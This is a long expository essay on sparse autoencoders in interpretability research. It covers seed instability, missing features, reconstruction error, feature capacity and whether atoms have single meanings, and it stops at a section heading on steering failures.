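Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and the choice of numbers shouldn't matter much if there is one correct dictionary to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in these starting numbers. Both had 32,768 atoms and received the same activations from Pythia 160M, a small open model, in the same order. They then paired the atoms of one dictionary with those of the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall.

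"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. It counted an atom as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same atom in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the atoms were shared for a Pythia model, and 30% were shared in dictionaries with about 131,000 atoms for Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's atoms had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched atoms were easy to label, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

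Longer training increased the overlap, but wider dictionaries and more active atoms reduced it. If wider dictionaries came closer to the true list, the hypothesis would predict that width increases the overlap. Autoencoders that penalize total strength agreed more than those that keep the k largest entries, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of atoms shared. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each design builds in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, so changing the design can reveal some concepts and hide others.

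In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to see which atoms recur, counting atoms as a match if their decoder directions were similar. About 52% of atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing stable atoms damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned parts of words for 39% of the unstable atoms but only 11% of the stable ones.

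The disagreement between seeds is less serious for the atoms that contribute most. More training doesn't remove it entirely, since about 8% of atoms were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

Individual unstable atoms rarely recurred, but together they spanned similar subspaces in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same pattern with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 features had true directions, so atoms can be unstable even when there are true directions to find. In a real model, though, instability could also mean that a subspace has no special directions, or that different dictionaries place their atoms at different points along the same curve.

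The atoms a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the share of atoms with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary's atoms would stay the same with more training data.

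Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct either. Every seed might produce the same nine combinations of colours and shapes. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that a lower L0 made atoms more stable, but too low an L0 produced wrong atoms in the artificial data. A researcher who chose settings only for stability could therefore get the same wrong atoms across seeds.

### One concept, two directions

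Even a perfect list of directions might not have one entry per concept. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, studied four models that place images and text in the same space, so that a picture lies near its caption. They trained separate autoencoders for images and text, then looked for pairs of atoms that were active on matching pictures and captions. They found one such pair for baseball, but the cosine between the two directions was only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees.

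An autoencoder trained on both kinds of input would reconstruct them better if it split baseball into two atoms. Lee and colleagues prove that if the dictionary has enough room and the features are very sparse, giving each direction its own atom approximately minimises the reconstruction error. Forcing the two directions to share one atom makes the labels tidier but the reconstruction worse.

The two baseball directions can be counted as one feature with two directions or as two features, "picture of baseball" and "text about baseball". Having two directions is a problem for anyone who identifies features by their human names and expects one direction for each, but not for someone who counts every direction as its own feature. Part of the angle between them may come from training two separate autoencoders, since different seeds alone can give different directions. The result doesn't transfer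 directly to language models, which process all their text through the same layers, and the Golden Gate Bridge atom in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to both text and pictures.

### Causes in the data and variables in the network

A deeper objection, raised in an online discussion about the usefulness of mechanistic interpretability, is that a sparse autoencoder might correctly find the sparse causes of the data, such as the objects that appear in it, without finding the variables the network computes with.

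The commenter imagined a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers infer what the user wants and summarise it in fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers use only these numbers to draw the animal. An autoencoder trained on those later layers would probably find atoms for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each request mentions only one or a few animals. A wider autoencoder might also find one for "fat giraffe". But the later layers don't use the concept of a giraffe to draw one. If someone set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, these layers would draw it, even if the model had never encountered one.

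The example suggests that sparsity can be the wrong thing to look for. Good summary variables combine freely. Temperature and volume, for example, describe a gas well because any temperature can go with any volume, and both always have a value. Sparse variables such as animal names are partly redundant, since the presence of "giraffe" makes "elephant" unlikely. A network that handles a huge variety of inputs would benefit from compressing such names into a few variables that can all be active together. An autoencoder trained to keep few atoms active would then undo this compression.

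Another participant replied that language models, unlike the drawing model, do a huge number of things but only about one at a time. A model rarely has to represent the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the structure of a computer program all at once, so it can reuse the same dimensions for different tasks. The variables for each task may combine freely, but they are still sparse overall because the task is rare. Limited dictionary width also pushes the autoencoder towards the right answer. With many other tasks to cover, it may not have room for a thousand animals and may learn the fifty variables instead.

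The reply gives a good reason why sparsity could help with language models, but it also implies when the method will fail. A wider dictionary has room for more individual animals, and with an L0 well below fifty, it can't use all fifty variables at once. The combinations that Leask and colleagues found in wider dictionaries fit this prediction, though they don't prove that GPT-2 uses the smaller parts.

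If atoms came only from the data, autoencoders trained on a network with random weights should find equally good ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried this with a random version of GPT-2, the share of stable atoms fell sharply, although automatic labels could still score well. The stable atoms therefore depend on something the model has learned, but they could still be by-products of it, since a trained drawing model would also respond consistently to giraffes. A better test is to change one proposed variable at a time, producing combinations that never occur in the data, and check whether later layers respond as they would to an unfamiliar animal with those properties.

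A network could also use both descriptions. Suppose some circuits read the animal and others read its attributes, and each animal's direction is the sum of its attribute directions. The same activation could then be written as either one animal atom or a sum of attribute atoms. A reconstruction that included both would count the elephant twice. Every feature would have a direction, but no single decomposition of the activation would contain all the features the network uses.

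### When sparse coding finds the true features

Identifiability theory studies when data determine their hidden causes. It offers defenders of the hypothesis a way to say when sparse coding should succeed. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables z, such as whether an image contains an elephant, produce the data. Under further conditions, a network trained to classify the data learns activations y that are a linear function of those variables:

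$$y = Az$$

Each column of A is the direction for one variable. Among other conditions, the data must preserve enough information to recover the variables, the classification task must require all of them, and training must reach the best possible solution. In an experiment illustrating the linearity, adding a vision model's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball gave a result close to its activation for a picture of both.

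The next step is to recover z from y, even though z has more entries. If two different codes, each with at most k non-zero entries, gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and multiplying it by A would give zero. This cannot happen if every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent, so in that case only one such code fits the activation.

This argument takes A as given, but an autoencoder also has to learn it, and that requires data where the features occur in enough different combinations and strengths. The coloured shapes don't vary enough, because a colour always comes with a shape and both always have strength 1. If the strengths varied independently, one atom could no longer reproduce every blue square, and an autoencoder limited to two active atoms could then learn the six original directions. A penalty on total strength would still favour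 extra combination atoms in a wide enough dictionary, because they reduce the total for a blue square with equal strengths from 2 to 1.41.

These results show that looking for sparse directions is reasonable, but they don't show that language models meet the theorems' conditions. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that assuming hidden variables generate the data is somewhat controversial. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as the amounts grow, but they assume that all the best solutions contain the same atoms, which is most of what a sceptic would question. The theorems also don't answer the objection about the drawing model, which was about what later layers do with an activation that contains the causes of the data.

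Most of the failures count against the method, not the hypothesis. Combination atoms, absorption and wrong atoms at a low L0 all appear in examples built with a true list of directions, so finding them in real dictionaries can't show that no such list exists. Dictionaries that recover hierarchies or use a different sparsity rule might do better. Disagreement between seeds mostly doesn't count against the hypothesis either, because imperfect training and a lack of special directions would both produce it.

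Evidence against a single correct list of features has to come from the network itself. If experiments showed that a language model uses both animals and attributes in the way described, no improvement in training the autoencoder would produce one complete dictionary. The two directions for baseball are modest evidence of this kind, but only against the claim that each named concept has one direction. For language models, the objection is still mainly an argument about what good computation would look like.

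However, the defence weakens the case for the hypothesis. Clear labels were already weak evidence where atoms tile a curve, and these failures show that labels can also mislead when the true features are simple directions. Successful steering wouldn't be conclusive evidence either, since even a blue-square atom would steer a model towards blue squares.

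## What sparse autoencoders leave out

Even if every atom in a dictionary were correct, the dictionary could still be incomplete. Templeton and colleagues couldn't estimate how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, but thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of having them all in their dictionary. They also wondered whether finding all the features was the right way to think about the problem.

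Part of their evidence was that common concepts usually had an atom and rare ones usually didn't. They gave the model the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and had a language model describe the most active atoms for each name. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. In a dictionary with N live atoms, a concept that appeared slightly less than once in N tokens had a 50% chance of having one. Roughly the same rule fitted all three dictionaries, which had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live atoms.

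By this rule, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes a dictionary with about a billion live atoms, 83 times as many as the largest one had. Templeton and colleagues expected the training data to grow in proportion, so training the dictionary would take about 83 × 83, or 7,000, times as much computing power. They thought that finding every feature in every layer this way would take much more computing power than training the model did.

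The rule predicts when a dictionary will have an atom for a concept. Like the missing London boroughs, it is evidence of missing features only if everything a model has learned has its own direction. Training rewards atoms for common combinations, such as the blue square, so a wide enough dictionary could have an atom for a borough even if the model had no separate direction for it.

In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco atom in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, which could be mere subdivision. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake atoms. This looks more like a real gap in the smallest dictionary, because none of its nearest atoms seemed related to earthquakes.

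### How many features could fit

A residual stream has at most tens of thousands of dimensions, so it isn't obvious that it could hold a billion features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many would fit. They distinguish between storing features linearly and being able to read them linearly:

$$\text{stored: } x = \sum_i z_i a_i \qquad\qquad \text{readable: } b_i \cdot x \approx z_i$$

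Here z_i is the strength of feature i, a_i is the direction that represents it, and b_i is a direction that a probe or a neuron can use to read it. The two directions can differ. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads the first feature along (1, 0) also picks up 0.6 of the second, while a probe that reads along (1, −0.75) picks up all of the first and none of the second. So a probe can read a feature accurately without finding the direction that represents it.

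The example of three arrows in a plane shows that an activation can store features' strengths even when the readings are wrong. When the first two features were present, their readings were 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1. Someone who knew that at most two features were present, and that strengths can't be negative, could still recover the correct strengths from the activation by searching the possible combinations, because only 1 and 1 fit.

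Suppose there are m features and at most k are present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, an old result from signal processing shows that the number of dimensions needed is at most proportional to

$$k \log\frac{m}{k}$$

Garg and colleagues prove that if every feature must be readable linearly, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, where k is the number of features present at once and m is the total number of features. They also prove that the number of dimensions can't be much smaller. Doubling k therefore takes about four times as many dimensions, compared with about twice as many when features don't have to be readable linearly. In both cases, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

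Their proof for the linear case also gives actual numbers. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k features together can't shift any reading by more than ε. Random directions can achieve this in d dimensions as long as m is below

$$e^{\,d\varepsilon^2/(4k^2)}$$

Suppose a stream has 4,096 dimensions, a common size, and each feature is either absent (0) or present (1). An error below 0.5 is then small enough to tell whether a feature is present.

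| Most features present at once | Total features guaranteed to be readable |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 trillion |
| 4 | 9 million |
| 5 | 28,000 |
| 6 | 1,200 |

When six features are present at once, the guarantee covers fewer features than there are dimensions. Real dictionaries often have an L0 of 60 or more, and with 60 of 12 million features present at once, this method would need about 940,000 dimensions.

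That figure is high because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible combination of features. On a typical input, the interference from 60 random directions mostly cancels out, leaving an error of about √(60/4,096), or 0.12. If a reading above 0.7 counts as "present", a rough calculation gives about one false alarm per 25 inputs across all 12 million features, and misses fewer than one of the 60 present features per input on average.

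So a lack of room is a poor argument against millions of undiscovered features. But the theorem does rule out reading all of them reliably when many can be present in any combination. Adding an offset and an activation function such as ReLU doesn't remove this limit, so the limit applies to neurons as well as probes. The theorem also doesn't show that models use the available room. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer can compute only as many readings as it has neurons, which suggests that layers do more than pick out features one at a time.

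### What the reconstruction error contains

If dictionaries only lack atoms for rare features, the reconstruction error should keep shrinking towards zero as they get wider. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that it instead seems to level off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what remains. (This Smith is Logan Smith, not the Lewis Smith who set out the strong feature hypothesis.)

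They took published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a matrix M that predicts the error from the original activation:

$$x - \hat{x} = Mx + r$$

They call Mx the linear error and the remainder, r, the nonlinear error. On held-out activations, the matrix explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. This was more than they expected, and they took it to mean that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

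The matrix predicted a smaller share of the error for wider dictionaries, which can happen without the nonlinear error growing. In a made-up example, a narrow dictionary leaves 30% of the activation's variance unexplained and the matrix predicts half of that, so the linear and nonlinear errors are 15% each. A wider dictionary leaves 24% unexplained and the matrix predicts three-eighths of that, so the linear error falls to 9% while the nonlinear error stays at 15%.

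Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error at a fixed L0 stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different widths, though it fell when more atoms could be active. In the other layers they checked, it also fell somewhat as width increased. When they extrapolated the trend for one middle layer of Gemma 2 9B to much wider dictionaries, some linear error remained as well.

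Their explanation divides the error into three sources:

| Source of error | Can a matrix predict it? | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features with no atom yet | Mostly | Shrinks |
| Dense content that a few atoms can't describe | Mostly | Little change |
| Mistakes by the autoencoder, such as wrong strengths or directions | Mostly not | Little change |

If this is right, the nonlinear error consists mostly of the autoencoder's own mistakes. The threat to the strong linear representation hypothesis would then be the dense content, which could be random noise or something like the onion representations in small recurrent networks. The linear error could be falling because the autoencoder captures missing one-dimensional features or because it tiles curves more finely.

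The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The researchers trained new autoencoders on each part of the error from one dictionary. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its atoms were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small for two supposedly different kinds of error. The researchers' method estimated the amounts of added dense noise and autoencoder error well in artificial activations built from an existing dictionary's atoms. It failed on activations built from random directions, even without added noise, so it may depend on details of the data that nobody can check in a real model.

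The encoder is another possible source of error, because it takes one linear reading per atom and so has the limits of linear reading. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, which chooses atoms step by step for each activation. They kept the same atoms and the same number active. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so the encoder is probably not the main source. The result also counts slightly against their explanation, because a better search should correct some of the autoencoder's mistakes. However, the remaining mistakes may be in the atoms themselves.

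Whatever the source of the error, adding either part of it back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. If the strong feature hypothesis is true, whatever a complete and correct dictionary leaves out should have no effect, so these dictionaries must be incomplete or inaccurate. The missing content could still be represented by directions, because correcting a wrong atom would also improve the predictions.

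They also found that a single linear probe could predict an activation's squared length almost perfectly. This seems to favour the view that features are directions, because a sum of perpendicular features with fixed strengths would give the same result. For example, if one feature adds (3, 0) when present and another adds (0, 4), the possible squared lengths are 0, 9, 16 and 25, and the dot product with (3, 4) gives exactly these values. But a linear probe can also predict the squared length of points on a circle if the circle's centre is away from zero, in a direction perpendicular to its plane, so the result is weak evidence that the features are one-dimensional.

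### Whether known concepts have atoms

Researchers can also start from concepts that a model clearly represents and look for their atoms. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification tasks such as recognising politicians, front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they chose the atoms, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those atoms alone. They compared it with ordinary probes trained on the model's full activations. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

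To make the comparison fair, they imagined someone who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When atom probes were among the options, this person picked them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score on new data was slightly lower than without them. Atom probes also gave no overall advantage with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where the researchers had expected interpretable atoms to help most.

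Many concepts had an atom that matched them well. One atom identified text about Italy with a score of 0.989. The score is the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another atom scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English, but only 0.64 on a French translation of the text, where it wasn't active on the phrase at all. Other concepts had no obvious match. The best atom for headlines from Barack Obama's presidency scored 0.782, and its description was about strings of numbers.

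In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for a concept that matters more for safety. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained on one set of requests and jailbreaks and tested on another. A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.999 on the new set. The best single atom did much worse and couldn't fit the training examples. Combinations of about 20 atoms fitted them but did worse than the linear probe on the new set.

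The original dictionary's training data contained no model-written chat replies. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap between the atoms and the linear probe. On the new set, a probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower than the probe on the original activations, or 0.039 lower when the dictionary had been trained further. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the relevant information but kept most of it, even though no single atom represented harmful intent well.

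Partly because of these results, the team decided to give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They acknowledged several possible explanations for the failure: the dictionary could lack the right atoms or have learned them badly, or the model might have no single concept of harmful intent. A linear probe can add up many features, such as danger, violence and deception, so its success doesn't show that harmful intent has its own atom. A dictionary that listed all the simpler features would be complete without an atom for harmful intent.

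In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that these experiments don't test completeness. He wouldn't necessarily expect probes restricted to a few atoms to generalise better than ordinary ones, even if the dictionary were perfect. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, agreed that people shouldn't revise their views because of this experiment alone, but thought such a large gap still meant that the atoms had missed the right concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues had also conceded that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage.

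Marks seems right about the comparison with linear probes. The more useful evidence about completeness is which concepts have an atom and how much information the reconstruction loses. Another participant pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the labels, much as the Othello model represented pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white". They suggested testing whether atoms predict the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses a request, instead of how people label the request.

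### Missing atoms or missing directions

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that wider dictionaries and better training data would supply the missing atoms. This is reasonable, because autoencoders can miss directions that exist. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. If autoencoders can miss simple directions, a missing atom in a real dictionary is weak evidence that the feature has no direction.

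The further training on chat data also supports the reply, since it closed half the gap without changing the language model. Limited width has less support as an explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million atoms and found that width made little difference to their probes, while a higher L0 helped. This isn't decisive, because a probe that combines many atoms can compensate for a missing one. But together with the constant nonlinear error in the middle layers, it suggests that adding atoms alone won't be enough.

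One could test the reply with less compute by training a dictionary on text that mentions a normally rare concept very often. If the frequency rule holds, the concept should then get an atom without the dictionary needing a billion others. If no atom appeared, neither rarity nor width would be a good explanation for its absence. Even if one did appear, it could be a combination of broader features, so it alone wouldn't show that the model has a direction for the concept.

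Changing the model's activations would be more informative. For the missing London boroughs, a researcher could replace the middle-layer activations for every token with the dictionary's reconstruction and ask the model which borough a street is in. If the model still answered correctly, the existing atoms would together be enough to identify the borough. If it failed, the researcher could add back the reconstruction error one direction at a time. If a single direction restored the right answers to many different questions about one borough, without affecting answers about other boroughs, that would be strong evidence that the dictionary was missing an atom for it. If the full error restored the answers but no single direction did, a wider dictionary might eventually reconstruct the information, but not by finding one missing direction.

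## Whether each feature has one meaning

Smith's objections to the monosemanticity assumption, that each atom has one understandable meaning, would stand even if every feature had its own direction.

### Dogs and greyhounds

Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into basic concepts. For example, "dog" seems to name one concept, but it also covers every breed. If "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple concepts, it's unclear whether one is simpler than the other, or whether a network should give greyhounds their own atom or treat them as a variation on dogs. He also asks whether anyone would expect everything in a human's or an insect's mind to match a basic concept.

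A defender of the hypothesis can accept most of this, because a good label doesn't have to name a basic concept. If an atom is active only on greyhounds, "greyhound" is a good label, even if the concept of a greyhound combines many simpler ones.

How many meanings a feature has depends on what we count as a meaning. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. One atom was labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it was also active on the exposure of a photograph. Suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a sentence about camera settings. The atom has three meanings if we count senses of "exposure", but only one if we count words. Counting meanings therefore can't replace testing whether a label predicts when an atom is active and what effects it has.

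### Variables with no match in the text

Smith's second objection is that an atom can have a single clear role in the model without corresponding to anything in the text, as a loop counter in a program would. Researchers have since measured how closely atoms in different layers are tied to words.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored 6,800 atoms from two Gemma 2 models in two ways. They multiplied each atom's direction by the model's output matrix to get the 20 tokens it promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the atom's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much turning up the atom makes the model favour a token from the list. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the reverse was true. Both scores were low in the layers between,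 where the researchers suggest that atoms play intermediate roles.

Internal variables would probably be in those middle layers, but the scores can't identify them. Both scores measure ties to particular tokens, so an atom for a mood or a theme would also score low. Such an atom can be easy to understand even though it isn't tied to a single word. In layer 17 of Llama's 32 layers, Ronge and colleagues found an atom for regret and mourning. It was active on words such as "grief" and "sorrow", and when they turned it up, the model completed "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a sad story.

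*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a milder version of Smith's case. An atom in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. The paper explains that describing those inputs means approximating all the computation leading up to the atom, which gets harder as models become more capable. Unlike a loop counter, this atom is easy to understand by its effect.

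### Meaning as use

Smith's third objection, adapted from a remark of Wittgenstein's, is that the meaning of an atom is its use in the network. If so, one atom could mean different things in different computations.

His example comes from studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, where a verb may have to agree with a noun several words back, as in "the keys that the man lost are". Various atoms seemed to signal whether the noun was singular or plural in this computation. But when he looked at the texts from the whole dataset that activated these atoms most, many of the atoms seemed to have a more specific role. He argues that this doesn't give them a more specific meaning within the relative-clause computation.

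Smith mentions this only briefly and gives no counts, but a made-up example shows how it could happen. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for "plural", (0, 1) is the direction for "animal", and the dictionary has an atom along (0.8, 0.6). The word "dogs", at (1, 1), has a dot product of 1.4 with this atom, while "keys", at (1, 0), has a dot product of 0.8. The top texts for the atom would therefore all be about groups of animals. But a later neuron that affects whether the model outputs "is" or "are" could depend only on the first coordinate, so the atom would act on that neuron as a plural signal. Real atoms can combine information in this way, since the atom for "short" in Gemma 2 2B also carried the information that the word starts with S.

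In the made-up example, "plural" and "animal" each keep one meaning throughout, and a better dictionary would separate them. The Pythia case is therefore good evidence that an atom's top-activating texts can hide what it does in a particular computation, but weaker evidence that the model's own variables change meaning with context. To show that, someone would have to find a direction that doesn't split into simpler parts and that later layers use differently in different contexts.

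### The regress argument

In his later review, Smith emphasised the regress argument most. Saying that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic atom doesn't explain how the atom recognises Arabic. If another part of the network has to understand the atom, that part's understanding needs explaining too, and so on without end. If nothing has to understand the atom, the explanation still leaves out how the recognition is done. An atom that only checks for letters of the Arabic alphabet could have the same label as one that is also sensitive to grammar, but the second would take much more explaining.

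This kind of mistake is called the homunculus fallacy, after the imagined little man in the head who watches what the eyes take in and would need another little man in his own head in order to see. Philosophers have a similar dispute about the language of thought, the theory that people think in an inner language. Its defenders can reply that nobody has to understand the inner symbols, because the symbols' causes and effects are enough to explain thinking.

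The same reply works for atoms. A pocket calculator's memory can store a 7 without understanding the number. The stored pattern counts as a 7 because pressing the "7" key produces it and the adding circuit uses it as a 7. An atom can be an intermediate variable in the same way, so the regress doesn't refute the claim that atoms are a network's main internal format.

The regress argument also doesn't seem to refute a modest form of monosemanticity, which claims only that a person can predict an atom's causes and effects from a short label. The person does any understanding required, so no regress starts. The argument is fatal to a stronger view, on which a model understands a concept because it has an atom for it. That view makes a catalogue of atoms look like a full explanation of what a model can do, but the entry "Arabic" doesn't describe how the model recognises the language.

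### What top texts leave out

Researchers can test whether short labels predict causes and effects. They usually infer the causes from the texts on which an atom is most active, and they knew this method could mislead before they applied sparse autoencoders to language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. Among sentences from novels, it was most active on those about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

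Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences. They didn't test autoencoder atoms, but researchers label atoms from the same kind of list of top-scoring texts. A clear pattern among those texts is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the direction for anything, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that such a pattern is only a correlation.

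Adding examples that activate a feature more weakly, as Bricken and colleagues did, helps only partly. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on examples from the whole range of activation could be too broad to mean much.

Neither kind of display includes texts on which the atom should have been active but wasn't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) looked for such texts by having a language model write new ones resembling those that activate an atom. It tested 1,347 atoms from Gemma 2 2B whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate an atom as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

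This is a good result for most of the atoms, but only about a fifth of the atoms sampled were suitable for the test. The test excluded rare atoms and those that needed a longer context, and these may well be harder to label.

Ronge and colleagues also found some labels that were badly wrong:

| Label | What the atom was active on |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | Words containing "coff", including "coffin" |
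| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Words after "cup of" or "drank", as in "cup of poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Words containing "mor", such as "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | 97% of all tokens |

The first three atoms each seem to have a meaning that fits in a short phrase. When the researchers suppressed the "coff" atom in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin, as expected from the corrected label. The fourth atom is a better counterexample because it is active on nearly every token, and no short label comes to mind for that. The researchers chose these cases by hand, so they don't show how common such atoms are.

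### What an atom does

A label can also correctly describe when an atom is active but be a poor guide to its effects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tests 29 atoms from Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. Steering with an atom for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 22%. An atom about immigration changed that second share by only 4%. An atom active on discussions of gender bias raised a measure of gender bias by 10% and a measure of age bias by 13%. The researchers noted that they had chosen the atoms by the contexts in which they were active, which doesn't guarantee that their effects will match.

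Arad and colleagues found few atoms with both a high input score and a high output score. One atom was active on the word "primary", but when they turned it up strongly, the model repeated "school". Another atom was good at making the model write about hair, although its input score was zero.

An atom can activate on one word and promote another without having two meanings. "School" often follows "primary", so an atom that represents "the last word was 'primary'" should make the model produce "school". That single meaning can explain both what activates the atom and what it does, but someone who expected it to make the model write "primary" would have predicted the wrong effect.

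The output score does help in choosing atoms to steer with. On a benchmark with scores from 0 to 2, filtering atoms by output score raised the average from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing with another team's lower results for unfiltered atoms. Prompting the model scored about 1.07.

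More interpretable dictionaries are only slightly better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 dictionaries and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between interpretability and steering performance, so the more interpretable dictionary also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship disappeared when they used only atoms with a large effect on the model's next-token predictions.

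An atom's connections to later atoms may be a better guide. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, from Anthropic's May 2026 update, Goel, Kauvar and Turner compared two atoms that were active on the word "green" and promoted similar tokens. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, it answered "green". Suppressing the first atom had no effect on this answer, but suppressing the second changed it to "red". The later atoms connected to the first were about the codes that web pages use for colours. When the model was asked about the code for green, suppressing the first atom changed the answer to the code for blue.

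They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking atoms, with only one atom in each group having a steering effect on a given prompt. They asked a language model to rank the atoms in each group. A score of 0 means that the model always ranked the atom with the effect first, and random guessing would give 0.5.

| Information about each atom | Score |
|---|---|
| Top texts | 0.457 |
| Top texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
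| Top texts and later atoms | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions based on the top texts were barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers had chosen atoms whose top texts looked alike. Using connections improved the predictions, but they were still poor. The sample was also small, with only ten groups.

These results support Smith's view that use matters. They also partly support his opponents, because once the connections were known, each green atom had a narrower label that fitted both its causes and its effects. But finding that label required knowledge of other atoms, so neither atom could be understood in isolation.

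In some networks, what activates an atom already agrees well with what the atom does to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes edits to road images that turned a green light red or added a stop sign or a pedestrian. Among the atoms that responded most to these edits, those whose activity rose more also tended to cause more braking when the researchers turned them up. Braking is a much simpler output than text, so this may be close to the best case.

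### When steering fails

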